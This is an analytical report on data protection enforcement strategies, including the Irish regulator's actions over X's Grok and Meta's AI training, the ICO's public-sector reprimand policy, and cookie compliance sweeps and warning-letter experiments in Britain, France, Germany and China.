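The Irish DPA took X to the High Court over its AI system Grok after talks failed. X had been training Grok on the public posts of its European users since 7 May 2024. The DPA told the court that X had refused to stop or to postpone Grok's next version, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

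In early August the DPA asked the High Court for an urgent order under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. That section lets the DPA ask the court to suspend, restrict or ban a use of data when people's rights need urgent protection. No lead authority had taken such action before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

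X called the proposed orders "draconian" and denied breaking the law, but on 8 August it agreed to suspend its use of the posts. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, had accepted that the case was urgent. She noted that X had introduced safeguards only months after it began using the data, and had not given them to all users at once (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

On 4 September X gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete the posts it had collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August, and not to use them. Its lawyer said X had already deleted them. The judge then struck out the case with the DPA's consent. An undertaking to a court is much stronger than one to a regulator, because breaking it can be contempt of court.

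The DPA thus got a result in about a month, far less time than its large inquiries take. But the result covered only 12 weeks of posts and did not limit how X could train AI on later ones. According to the law firm RPC's *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* (2024), a company in X's position may have to delete the training data but has no obligation to delete the resulting model. Rite Aid's settlement, in contrast, required the company to delete its algorithms as well.

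The court never decided whether X had broken the law. On the day the case ended, the DPA asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to training AI models, and the Board issued one in December. The DPA had secured a quick result for X's users and left the general question to a body that could answer it for every company.

The DPA kept investigating X. In 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European posts to train Grok. It opened another in February 2026, after Grok users made sexualised images of real people without their consent, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). By then the DPA had five large inquiries open into the company, The Irish Times reported.

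In November 2026 the DPA asked X to stop training AI on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cites POLITICO.

None of these later events shows that X broke its undertaking, which covered only the posts from summer 2024. A promise about how X trains AI in general would have protected people for longer, but X would have been much less likely to give it. X complied with the 2026 request after refusing similar ones in 2024, perhaps because it had learned that the DPA was prepared to go to court. The data from Grok Bot may also have mattered less to X than 12 weeks of posts.

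### Meta's pause

Meta had given way two months before X, without a court case. It planned to train its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe from late June 2024. noyb complained to DPAs in 11 countries, and the Irish DPA asked Meta to wait. Meta paused the plan in mid-June. (Brazil's DPA instead ordered Meta to suspend similar training a few weeks later.)

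The pause lasted almost a year in the EU. In Britain, Meta announced in September 2024, after talks with the ICO, that it would go ahead. It began training on EU users' posts in late May 2025, after the Irish DPA had required clearer information for users, measures to limit the data used and protections for under-18s. McCann FitzGerald reports that LinkedIn had to make similar changes. The DPA had not approved either company's use of the data or found that it complied with the law.

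Meta's users gained better information and more time to object, but not the right to be asked first, which noyb wanted. The pause also gave the European Data Protection Board time to publish its opinion on AI models before Meta began training.

The Irish DPA now holds talks like these about many products before their launch. Between 2021 and 2025 it engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries and aimed at finding serious risks before a product reaches the European market. AI was only part of this work. In 2025, the DPA had 298 such contacts with multinational technology companies, out of 1,222 in total, according to William Fry's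 *A record breaking year*.

One of the products was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Before its European launch in July 2025, the DPA reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment, asked for a demonstration and got OpenAI to give users clearer information. Changing a product is usually cheapest before launch, so firms have less reason to resist.

The talks could also make later enforcement harder if a firm argues that the regulator had already seen its plans. The Irish DPA tries to prevent this by stating that early contact does not give firms "carte blanche or advance approval" (quoted in Mason Hayes & Curran, *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*). The public also has little way to find out what the DPA asked for and did not get.

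### Does negotiation need a threat?

According to the theory behind the enforcement pyramid, persuasion works because the firm knows that the regulator can take harsher action. The X case fits this well, since X refused when the DPA asked but agreed within days when the DPA went to court.

The type of threat seems to matter as well as its size. The global platform in the earlier example faced a €100 million fine with an expected cost of only €13.9 million. If it cared only about money, it would agree to a change that costs €5 million but refuse one that costs €50 million.

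Now suppose the regulator asks a court to suspend a product that earns the platform €10 million a month. If the court is 60% likely to agree and the suspension would last a year, the expected cost is €72 million, almost all of it within the year. The platform should now accept the €50 million change. These figures are assumptions, but they help explain why a DPA that had collected only a small part of its fines could still get X to act so quickly.

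Other cases fit the theory less well. The recruitment companies accepted the ICO's recommendations without any announced threat of a fine, and Meta paused its AI training when the DPA asked. But the ICO could have investigated the companies, and Meta faced complaints in 11 countries. Every regulator in these cases had stronger powers in reserve, so the cases don't show what negotiation achieves without such powers. The safest conclusion is that firms will make cheap changes under a distant threat, but will make expensive ones only if the threat is likely to be carried out soon.

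A threat that persuades a firm to sign may still be too weak to make it keep its promise. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 and paid a penalty in 2019 for breaking it, after journalists had exposed a problem that its assessor had missed. The promises that seem to have held best were specific, had a date or a clear end point, and cost the firm little compared with breaking them. Starbucks's 15 actions and X's promise to delete a defined set of posts fit this description, but in both cases the public evidence of compliance rests partly on the firm's own statement.

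A small regulator can check that undertakings are kept if it plans the time in advance. Suppose the ten-person team from the earlier example needs ten days to negotiate an undertaking and two more to check it a year later. In its 800 days, it could negotiate 80 undertakings without checking them, or negotiate and check 66. Even 66 is about twice the 32 small fines it could issue in the same time.

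## Guidance first and public reprimands

An undertaking binds one firm, and the regulator spends days negotiating it. Published guidance can serve every firm that reads it. The regulator needs no evidence against anyone to publish it, and firms can seldom appeal against it because it adds no duty to those already in the law. (Courts do sometimes examine guidance, as the Conseil d'État did with the CNIL's model cookie banner.)

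Guidance can also help a DPA show later that a breach was negligent, because a firm will struggle to argue that it could not have known about a duty the regulator had already explained clearly.

But guidance has no force of its own. A firm that earns money from a breach can understand the guidance and carry on. Other firms never realise that it applies to them, like the British employers who did not accept that their recruitment software was making decisions. Guidance can also constrain the regulator, since a firm that followed a lenient text has a good defence if the regulator later takes a stricter view.

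A public reprimand is one step harsher than guidance. It names an organisation, describes what went wrong and recommends improvements, which shames the organisation and also instructs others. In Britain an organisation can comment before the ICO issues a reprimand, but afterwards it cannot appeal to a tribunal and can only ask a court for judicial review. Fines take far longer to settle. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 over children's data, and in May 2026 a tribunal was still hearing arguments about whether the ICO had the power to impose the fine.

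### The British trial of 2022 to 2024

In June 2022 the ICO (2022) announced a two-year trial of a softer approach to public bodies. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, argued that fines deter public bodies less than companies because no shareholder or director loses money. He said fines come out of the budget for services, so the people whose data leaked are "punished twice". Edwards planned to rely more on reprimands and enforcement notices (the British form of corrective order) and to fine only in the most serious cases.

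In return, the ICO promised more help. According to its *Post-implementation review* (2024), the extra contact went mainly to a network of chief operating officers from 11 central government bodies, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Edwards spoke at the network's meetings, and the ICO asked members what they had changed after particular reprimands. Councils, hospitals and police forces also faced lower fines, but got little of the extra contact.

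Sparing public bodies was fairly common in Europe. The ICO compared the 30 countries that apply the GDPR and listed 21 with different penalties for public bodies. More than a third of the 30 do not fine them at all.

During the trial the ICO issued about 77 reprimands, of which 60 (roughly 80%) went to public bodies. That was 54% more than the 39 that public bodies received in the previous two years, though the pandemic may have depressed the earlier number. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2025) applied the 54% to all 77 reprimands, although that figure covers only the 60 to public bodies. The most common cause, with 21 cases, was disclosing personal data to the wrong people. In four of these, staff had put recipients in the "CC" field of an email, so that everyone could see who else received it. Another 13 cases concerned people's requests for their own data. The ICO used enforcement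 notices and warnings less than it had expected to.

### The £22 million difference

The ICO fined public bodies a total of £1.2 million and estimated that the fines could have reached £23.2 million without the policy. These totals cover 12 cases, of which the ICO reduced the fine in four and issued a reprimand instead in eight.

Three of the 12 cases ended after the trial, including the one with the largest fine, £750,000 for the Police Service of Northern Ireland. Without those three, the totals fall to about £480,000 in fines imposed and £15.3 million in proposed fines that were avoided or reduced. A proposed £10 million fine on the Department for Education makes up two thirds of the second figure. The bodies could also have argued the proposed amounts down.

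It is even less clear how much money the policy saved public services. Fines go to the Treasury, so a fine on a central department returns to the government that funds it. Officials in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland pointed out that their governments would lose the money permanently. The Department for Work and Pensions told the ICO that a fine would not have directly affected its front-line services, because it has a legal duty to serve everyone who qualifies. The argument that fines punish the victims therefore seems stronger for councils, hospitals and police forces than for the central departments that received most of the ICO's attention.

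### Split results

To judge the trial, the ICO surveyed data protection officers, who advise organisations on the law and monitor compliance. It used answers from 22 officers in central government and the devolved administrations. It also held workshops and interviews, collected comments from officers elsewhere in the public sector, and spoke to its own staff.

Ten of the 22 officers said their organisation had introduced or improved procedures because of the policy. Eight said the extra contact had improved compliance and eight saw no change. The ICO summarised each of these groups of eight as a "third".

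The ICO's surveys of the chief operating officers provide more concrete evidence. After the Department for Work and Pensions received a reprimand for failing to black out personal details in a document, the ICO asked the other departments how they would respond. Six months later, seven of the ten that answered had changed their procedures, four had tested existing ones, and two gave no update. The reprimand seems to have affected at least seven other large organisations, although the ICO relied on their own accounts.

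Reprimands also helped some officers get their managers' attention. The Ministry of Defence said that a reprimand over late replies to people's requests for their data had helped it find the staff to clear the backlog. Some officers found it useful to know how large the fine would otherwise have been, because they could show managers a real sum. But another organisation had begun work as soon as it discovered the breach, and had fixed nearly everything before its reprimand arrived.

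Officers in the wider public sector were less positive. Several said the weaker threat of fines had made it harder to win resources or keep managers interested. One had avoided telling colleagues about the policy, because staff who thought they could be fined were more careful. An officer in policing said senior colleagues now saw data protection as less important, and a health trust said the policy had done "more harm than good". When public bodies discussed a breach with the ICO, they often began by saying that the policy protected them from a fine.

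| | Central government | Rest of the public sector |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Lower fines, more reprimands, regular contact with senior managers | Lower fines, more reprimands |
| Awareness | All 22 officers knew that the ICO published reprimands | About two thirds had at least some awareness of the policy |
| Officers' influence | Unchanged for just over half, lower for 18%, higher for 14% | Repeated reports of lower influence |
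| Data breaches reported in the trial's second year, compared with the year before the trial | Down 9% | Up 26% in local government, health and education |

The threat that these officers missed had been small in practice. According to its *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024), the ICO decided 18,297 complaints about public bodies in the 18 months before the trial and took regulatory action on one of them. It took no regulatory action on such complaints in the first 18 months of the trial. The policy therefore hardly changed the chance that a complaint would lead to a sanction, but managers learned from it how low that chance was. A small regulator that announces a policy of leniency may lose deterrence that it had with almost no enforcement.

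It could keep more of that deterrence by stating early on, with examples, what will still lead to a fine. Some of the ICO's own staff at first believed it had stopped fining public bodies. The ICO took 18 months to issue a fine that illustrated what "egregious" meant. It said this fine, on the Ministry of Defence, helped correct the misunderstanding.

### What the review could not measure

The ICO reviewed its own policy, but the economists who did the review had not helped to design or run the trial, and they published many unfavourable comments. The evidence is largely opinion, however, and the main survey had only 22 officers, so one person's answer moves a result by almost five percentage points.

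The comparison over time is weak too. The first survey, in November 2022, came five months after the trial began. It covered 23 officers in central government and 5 in the devolved administrations, and the final one covered 14 and 8. The share of officers reporting high or moderate support from senior managers rose from 78% to 86%, but this was 22 out of 28 in the first survey and 19 out of 22 in the last. Officers who had benefited from the contact may also have been more willing to answer. Many respondents were judging a policy that spared their own employers from fines.

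The data on breaches and complaints come closer to measuring outcomes. Public bodies reported 11% more breaches per quarter during the trial than in the 18 months before it, and complaints about them rose 8%. Only the increase in breach reports was statistically significant. The ICO warned against attributing either increase to the policy, because an organisation can suffer a cyber attack despite good precautions, and a complaint does not prove a breach. As with Ireland's breach notifications, the number of reports also depends on whether staff notice breaches and report them.

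However, reports fell in central government, which got the extra contact, and rose in local government, health and education, which did not. This pattern is what one would expect if contact worked and lower fines alone did harm. But central government reported only 220 breaches in the year before the trial, so a few dozen cases could account for the whole change there. The ICO also chose the central departments deliberately, and they differ from schools and hospitals in many other ways.

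For a better test, a regulator could give regular contact to 20 of 40 councils, chosen at random, and compare how many requests for personal data each group answers by the legal deadline.

### Continuation and criticism

Edwards had already decided to keep the policy, so the ICO's 2025 consultation covered only its scope and what counts as an egregious case. According to the ICO's *Summary of responses to our consultation on the revised approach*, 63% of the 112 respondents agreed with its description of egregious cases, and nine called for tougher enforcement. Others suggested an automatic fine after three serious breaches in 18 months, independent audits after a major breach, and a right of appeal against reprimands. The ICO did not adopt the automatic fine, saying that its rules already took account of recent breaches.

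The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (November 2025) confirmed that the policy would continue. Edwards cited the ICO's work with Scottish councils on requests for personal data, after which almost half of the councils answered at least 90% on time. This is a better measure than an opinion survey, but Edwards did not give the figure from before the work began.

By then critics were attacking the ICO's whole enforcement record. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, compared the ICO's figures with those of the previous year:

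| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations under the UK GDPR | 285 | 43 |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 |
| Fines under the UK GDPR | 3 (£13 million) | 2 (£3.8 million) |
| Complaints with no response within 90 days | 15% | 70% |

The ICO blamed the slower responses on a growing caseload, but complaints had risen by only 6.5%. Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, attributed the weak enforcement to the ICO's internal culture, weak accountability and a commissioner who did not believe in fines. He rejected a shortage of resources as the explanation, since the ICO has about 1,000 staff and is probably the best-resourced DPA in the world.

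The fall in reprimands is a particular problem for the ICO because reprimands were supposed to replace fines. The ICO issued about 38 a year during the trial, nine in the year after it and seven in 2025/26, according to its *Objective 1*. So few reprimands give public bodies little to learn from and do little to deter them.

The public sector policy does not explain the whole decline either. The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen 'collapse in enforcement activity,' rights coalition says* reported that the ICO investigated more than 99% of the 605 ransomware incidents reported to it in 2019 and 2020. It investigated 87 of 1,253 in 2023 (7%) and 19 of 440 in the first half of 2024 (4%). Ransomware victims include many private companies, which the policy did not cover. Some selection was sensible, because investigating every incident would take a great deal of staff time, but a drop this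 large leaves companies with weak security much less to worry about.

### The open letter of November 2025

The dispute reached its height over a leak at the Ministry of Defence. In 2022 the ministry disclosed a spreadsheet with data on almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. Up to 100,000 people, including relatives, were at risk. Research submitted to a parliamentary committee suggested that at least 49 people had been killed as a result. The ICO had fined the ministry £350,000 over an earlier leak of Afghans' email addresses, but it did not open a formal investigation into this one.

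Edwards told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the ministry's secrecy rules had limited the notes ICO staff could keep. Those rules explain the lack of records better than the lack of an investigation. The ICO reserves fines for egregious cases, and after it took no formal action over such a dangerous leak, other public bodies had good reason to think they were safe from enforcement.

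On 21 November 2025 more than 70 campaign groups, academics and lawyers asked the committee to investigate the ICO. Their letter, published as Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), described a "collapse in enforcement activity" and claimed a strong correlation between weak enforcement and a surge in breaches. The evidence for the correlation is thin, because the letter relies on the 11% and 8% increases from the ICO's trial, which compare two short periods, and only one of the increases is statistically significant. The fall in investigations and reprimands is much better documented, and criticism of it is serious even without proof that it caused more breaches.

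The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied on 26 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Open Rights Group*, 2025). In July 2026, 20 groups and experts sent a letter again urging the committee to open an inquiry (Open Rights Group, *Data Security Inquiry and eVisa*, 2026).

Edwards answered the critics in a 2026 speech, reported in Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists ‘we won’t react to noise’* (2026). He said the ICO had to use its tools carefully and could not investigate every report. He expected complaints to reach 75,000 in 2025/26, up from 40,000 two years earlier. He is right that a regulator with that caseload has to choose, but that doesn't show that the ICO chose the right cases.

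Fines have since risen steeply. The ICO imposed £33.8 million in 2025/26, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026*. Two fines, on the outsourcing company Capita (£14 million) and the online forum Reddit (£14.47 million), made up 84% of the total. Little of the increase came from fines on public bodies. Among the year's fines that the ICO describes, the only one on a public body was £66,000 for Police Scotland.

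The ICO also signed an agreement with the government in January 2026, in which the government promised a central data protection team, training for all civil servants and a published yearly statement on its compliance. The agreement resembles an undertaking by a whole government, with the yearly statement as its main check.

Edwards resigned in June 2026 after a workplace investigation (Muncaster, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*, 2026). The Information Commission, which has the same powers, replaced the ICO on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The old law gave every power to one commissioner, and the public sector policy rested on his discretion. A board now makes decisions collectively and could change the policy without new legislation.

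### Who responds to guidance

The ICO cites a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which an organisation complies if it knows and understands the rules, wants to follow them and is able to. Guidance mainly improves knowledge. It can do little for an organisation without money or staff, and one British officer told the ICO that "lack of sufficient resources trumps everything."

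Many organisations want to comply, at least when it is cheap. The economist Winston Harrington built a model in 1988 to explain why American firms mostly obeyed environmental rules despite few inspections and low fines. In the model, firms are very likely to comply when it costs them little. In a more recent survey, also cited by the ICO, only 19% of businesses said that avoiding a fine was their main reason for complying with data protection rules, while 34% named staying competitive. Firms have a reason to give the more flattering answer, so the true share that responds mainly to fines is probably higher.

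Guidance has much less effect on a firm that profits from the breach. Google has plenty of lawyers, yet it took almost two years to apply the CNIL's 2021 decision on refusing cookies to new accounts. Clearer guidance would probably not have made it act sooner.

This difference determines whether guidance is a good use of a small regulator's time. Suppose 1,000 firms break the same rule, 700 because they do not know about it and 300 knowingly, because they profit from the breach. The ten-person team from the earlier example has 800 days, enough for 32 small fines, so each firm has a 3.2% chance of a fine. If the team instead spends 100 days writing and publicising guidance, and half of the 700 uninformed firms then comply, 350 breaches end. The remaining 700 days are enough for 28 fines among 650 firms, which raises each firm's chance to 4.3%.

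If all 1,000 firms know the rule and profit from breaking it, the guidance changes nothing and the team issues four fewer fines. These figures are assumptions, but a regulator should probably find out why firms break a rule before deciding how to respond. Calling 20 firms might take a few days.

Guidance also has to reach the people it is meant for. The ICO published 41 reprimands on its website between April 2023 and June 2024, and by the end of August 2024 each had between 345 and 2,790 views, including views by journalists and the ICO's own staff. Data protection officers complained that they could not search the reprimands by topic, and one suggested that the ICO send them the lessons directly. Emailing a short summary to every registered officer would cost almost nothing compared with the investigation behind each reprimand.

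Some DPAs, including Britain's, also run regulatory sandboxes, in which the regulator advises a firm while it develops a product. A sandbox gives the firm answers about its own case, which general guidance cannot, and teaches the regulator's staff about new technology. But it lacks the main advantage of guidance, because the regulator helps only one firm at a time. If each project took 40 days, helping 20 firms a year would take up all of the ten-person team's free time. The regulator can partly make up for this by publishing what it learned from each project, so that other firms can use the answers. Like voluntary audits, sandboxes also tend to attract firms that already want to comply.

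## Sector-wide checks followed by warning letters

Firms that read guidance still have to work out whether they are breaking the rule. In a sweep, the regulator works this out for them and tells each firm what it got wrong. A sweep usually has five steps:

1. The regulator chooses a few requirements that it can test from outside, without asking the firm for documents.
2. It defines a group, such as the country's most visited websites, and tests every member.
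3. It writes to each firm that fails, names the fault and sets a deadline.
4. It tests those firms again after the deadline.
5. It starts formal proceedings against firms that still fail.

Warning letters depend heavily on the check that precedes them. In *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, Utz, Michels and colleagues set three conditions for the faults they would report to thousands of website owners: the law had to apply to the recipient, the fault had to be a clear breach, and the test had to produce few false positives. They excluded manipulative banner designs because a person has to judge each one.

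Testing a whole group also lets the regulator measure the share of firms that complied before and after it acted, which it cannot do from complaints.

### Britain's 1,000 most popular websites

In late 2023 the ICO wrote to 53 of Britain's 100 most visited websites about their cookies, and 52 of them responded and changed how they used advertising cookies (Slaughter and May, *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech*). The ICO also published its warning letter so that other sites could correct themselves (IAPP, *ICO releases cookie compliance deficiencies letter to top websites*, 2023). By January 2025 it had checked the top 200 sites, written to 134 of them, and announced that it would extend the check to 1,000 sites (ICO, 2025).

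The results published by the ICO in December 2025 form a funnel:

| Stage | Websites | Share of the 585 that failed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first test | 415 | – |
| Failed the first test | 585 | 100% |
| Failed at first but passed a later test | 564 | 96% |
| Received a preliminary enforcement notice | 17 | 3% |
| Still failing in December 2025 | 21 | 4% |

The ICO uses a preliminary enforcement notice to warn a firm that it intends to issue a binding order. The 17 sites that received one overlap with the other rows, since the ICO reported that nearly all the sites it threatened with enforcement then complied. By April 2026, only eight of the 1,000 sites were still failing, according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026).

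Few other enforcement strategies have changed the practices of so many firms with so few formal steps. But the letters alone did not achieve the full 96%, because some sites would have fixed the fault anyway and suppliers of cookie banners were changing their defaults in the same period. The ICO could have measured the letters' effect by testing the sites ranked 1,001 to 2,000 at the start and end of the year without writing to them.

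### An independent test with a different result

*The UK Website Health Check 2026* (2026), published in March by the Birmingham web agency ALT Agency, reported a much worse result. Testers opened 200 well-known sites in a clean browser and recorded every cookie set before they touched the cookie banner. Every site had a banner, but 120 (60%) had already set analytics or marketing cookies.

Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* set this result against the ICO's claim of success. The two tests measured different things, however:

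| | ICO | ALT Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The 1,000 most popular in Britain | 200 well-known consumer sites, ten from each of 20 sectors |
| Date of test | Each site's most recent test, up to December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Cookies counted | Advertising | Analytics and marketing |
| What was tested | Cookies before a choice, cookies after a refusal, and whether refusing was as easy as accepting | Cookies before a choice |
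| Passed | 979 of 1,000 | 80 of 200 |

If all 200 of the agency's sites were also among the ICO's 1,000, at most 21 of them could have been failing the ICO's tests in December, so at least 99 of the agency's 120 failures would have passed the ICO's tests. The agency's wider definition probably explains many of these. A site that runs Google Analytics before visitors make a choice about cookies, but holds back its advertising cookies, would pass the ICO's test and fail the agency's. The agency combined analytics and marketing cookies in one total, so its report does not show how many sites failed on analytics alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed Britain's consent rule for some cookies that only produce visitor statistics, so some of these failures may be lawful.

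Other sites may have gone back to their old practices since the ICO tested them, or may never have been on its list. The agency may also have put some cookies in the wrong category. It sells the website maintenance it recommends as the fix, so it has an interest in a bad result, just as the ICO has an interest in a good one.

The agency's figure therefore does not refute the ICO's, but it shows how little the ICO's covers. A 99% pass rate on three tests of advertising cookies does not mean that 99% of sites obey the cookie rules. Running the ICO's three tests on the agency's 200 sites, all on the same day, would settle most of the disagreement.

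### France's cookie campaign

The CNIL gave websites more warning than the ICO did, then sent binding orders instead of warning letters. It published new cookie guidelines in October 2020 and gave websites six months to adjust. From April 2021 it checked websites online and sent orders, in batches, to those that did not make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. Ignoring an order could lead to a fine of up to 2% of turnover.

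The CNIL sent the first batch of letters to 20 organisations and gave them one month to comply, according to its *Cookies equally easily accepted or refused* (2021). In July, it reported that all 20 had complied, and it sent about 40 more letters. The CNIL reported in *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* that, soon after the second batch's September deadline, 30 organisations had complied, four had asked for more time because of technical or operational problems, and four had not replied.

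In December the CNIL sent about 30 more orders. Its latest checks had found that some sites with a proper refusal button still set advertising cookies after the visitor refused, which a check of the banner alone would have missed.

The CNIL made 125 checks and issued 94 orders in total, and it closed all three batches after the sites complied. It also measured the wider effect, which few regulators do. From January 2021 to August 2022 it monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France and counted the third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site itself, that were placed before the visitor clicked on anything. The CNIL found that the share of sites with more than six such cookies fell from 24% to 12%, and the share with none rose from 20% to 29%.

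The fall from 24% to 12% represents about 120 sites, more than the 94 organisations that received orders. Some sites must therefore have changed without an order, unless several belonged to the same organisation. Regulators hope a visible campaign will have this effect. But the CNIL had no comparison group, and it was fining Google, Facebook and Amazon during the same period, so nobody can separate the effect of the orders from that of the fines.

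The CNIL also cautioned that it had measured tracking rather than compliance, because a site may need some third-party cookies to work. 71% of the sites still set at least one third-party cookie before the visitor had made a choice. The first measurement came three months after the guidelines, so it missed any changes that sites made immediately.

### Do letters themselves change anything?

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Germany, reported in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020). The researchers looked for websites that used Google Analytics without shortening visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device on the internet. German regulators considered this a breach of the GDPR. A program could detect the fault with certainty, and the owner could fix it by changing a setting.

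Of about 1.3 million German sites, 12.7% had the fault. The researchers chose 4,754 of the sites with the fault and randomly assigned most of them to one of 18 versions of a notice. The notice came by letter or email from a private citizen, a group of computer scientists or a group of law researchers. It described the fault as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could lead to a fine. A control group of 606 sites received no notice (Maass 2021, *Effective Notification Campaigns*, conference slides).

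The first notices went out in July 2019. This is how many owners had fixed the fault about a month later, before any reminder:

| What varied | Version | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Control group | 7% |
| Medium | Letter | 44% |
| | Email | 34% |
| Sender | Law researchers | 45% |
| | Private citizen | 40% |
| | Computer scientists | 39% |
| Message | Harm to privacy | 30% |
| | Breach of the GDPR | 43% |
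| | Breach and possible fine | 50% |

A reminder in August raised the overall share from 41.2% to 56.6%, compared with 9.2% in the control group. The share ranged from 33.9% for emails in which computer scientists warned about privacy to 76.3% for letters in which law researchers described a legal breach. All the law researchers' reminder letters mentioned fines by mistake, so the first month's figures give a cleaner comparison of the messages.

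In a survey after the experiment, only 12.7% of owners said they had known about the missing setting, and almost one in five had not known that their site used Google Analytics at all. More than a third of those who fixed the fault removed Google Analytics altogether. Like the 700 uninformed firms in the earlier example on guidance, most owners had not known about the problem, but each of them received a notice by name.

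The notices also created work for the researchers, who received 946 emails, 41 letters and 56 phone calls. About 200 recipients asked for help, some offering the password to their web server, and 19 complained. Nearly half of those notified used an online tool the researchers had built so that owners could test their own sites. A regulator that sends hundreds of letters needs something similar, or its staff will spend the following weeks answering recipients.

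Automated emails were far less effective. In November 2021 Utz and colleagues emailed the owners of sites that lacked a privacy policy, set tracking cookies without valid consent or collected personal data over unencrypted connections. More than 115,000 sites, spread across several countries, had at least one of these faults, and the researchers kept a fifth of their whole sample as a control group. A week later, the share of sites that had fixed a given fault was at most 1.4 percentage points higher among those notified than in the control group. Warning owners about fines made no measurable difference.

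Poor delivery explains part of this result. The researchers collected addresses automatically from the websites or guessed them, and at least one email reached the recipient's mail server for only 55.5% of the notified sites. Even if the whole effect came from those sites, it would be only about 2.5 points among them. The emails were in English, whatever the owner's language, and were openly part of a scientific study. Writing a privacy policy or installing a working consent banner also takes longer than changing a setting.

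The senders in both experiments had no power to punish anyone, so a letter from a regulator may work better. A regulator can probably gain more by posting a clear explanation of one fault to the right address than by sending automated emails to ten times as many firms. The German researchers spent about €5,000 on postage.

### noyb's draft complaints

On 31 May 2021, noyb sent a more specific warning to more than 500 companies whose cookie banners it considered unlawful. Each received a draft of the complaint that noyb would file with a DPA unless the company fixed its banner within a month.

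The companies corrected 42% of the faults in that time, according to noyb (2021). But 82% of the companies still had at least one fault, and noyb filed 422 complaints with DPAs in ten countries. Among companies with the relevant fault, 68% stopped ticking consent boxes in advance and 42% added a button to reject cookies, but only 18% made consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

Thirty-six large sites, including Amazon, Twitter, Google and Facebook, refused to change anything. Some companies told noyb that they feared losing out to competitors who would not comply, and others wanted a clear ruling from a DPA first. A regulator can answer both objections better than a campaign group can, because it can also check the competitors and issue the ruling itself.

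In March 2022 noyb sent another 270 draft complaints and gave the recipients 60 days to comply. By then many sites that it had scanned but never contacted had improved, so it had to scan them all again, according to noyb's *More Cookie Banners to go* (2022). noyb attributed the improvements to general deterrence, but also thought that banner suppliers might have told their customers about the complaints. Without a control group, it could not tell how many of these sites would have changed anyway. It later filed 226 more complaints with 18 DPAs, according to Techzine's *EU privacy advocate goes after non-compliant cookie banners on websites*.

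Events in Belgium later weakened the threat. The Belgian DPA (2026) received a few dozen of the complaints in 2021. In 2025 a Brussels court annulled the DPA's decision in a separate noyb case about cookie banners, ruling that noyb had abused the right to complain. The DPA then dismissed 16 complaints from the mass campaign, partly because it believed noyb had directed the complainants instead of acting on their instructions. It planned to dismiss another, against the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, but Austria's DPA objected. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Board (2026) found no abuse and instructed the Belgian DPA to examine the complaint on its merits. That examination began in July, more than five years after noyb's first letters.

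### China's app campaigns

China has run much larger sweeps and imposed penalties much faster. Since October 2019 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has led four campaigns against mobile apps that misuse personal data. By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed more than 3.2 million apps, and app stores had removed at least 3,000, or about one in a thousand.

For *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025), Jing, Li and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on compliance during the campaigns. According to the engineers, officials or private testing firms check a selection of apps, mostly popular ones, every month or two. The government publishes the names of apps that fail, and their owners typically have five working days to submit a corrected version. App stores remove the app if that version also fails. The stores must also check each new app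 before offering it.

The stores thus do much of the testing, and their standards differ. Eight of the 18 engineers had received conflicting reports on the same app from different stores. The stores use different tools, update them at different times and sometimes outsource the work. One store might name the line of code at fault, while another gave only a general description of the problem. Two engineers could not reproduce a reported breach because it appeared only on the phone model the store had used.

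Apps also fell out of compliance after passing. Five engineers described apps that had met the stores' rules until the stores changed those rules. One recalled that Bluetooth information came to count as personal data within a month. Other apps changed after the review, because developers can add features without submitting a new version to the store. One engineer said it was widespread for companies to evade the review by remotely switching off intrusive data collection and switching it back on afterwards.

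Six of the engineers still believed that the campaigns had reduced the number of intrusive apps, and one remembered working on a flashlight app that had read users' calendars and signed them up for paid services. The researchers cite other studies that also found improvements. The researchers' own evidence consists of opinions from engineers recruited mostly through online privacy-compliance groups, and they did not interview officials or app stores. They also point out that companies have few ways to challenge a wrong result, which matters a great deal when penalties follow within a week.

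### When sweeps fail

An outside test cannot detect breaches that happen inside a company, and a simple test can also miss breaches that are visible from outside. For example, a scan that opened only home pages would have missed the cookies that Google set while people were creating accounts, for which the CNIL fined it in 2025. Firms that know what the test covers may fix only that.

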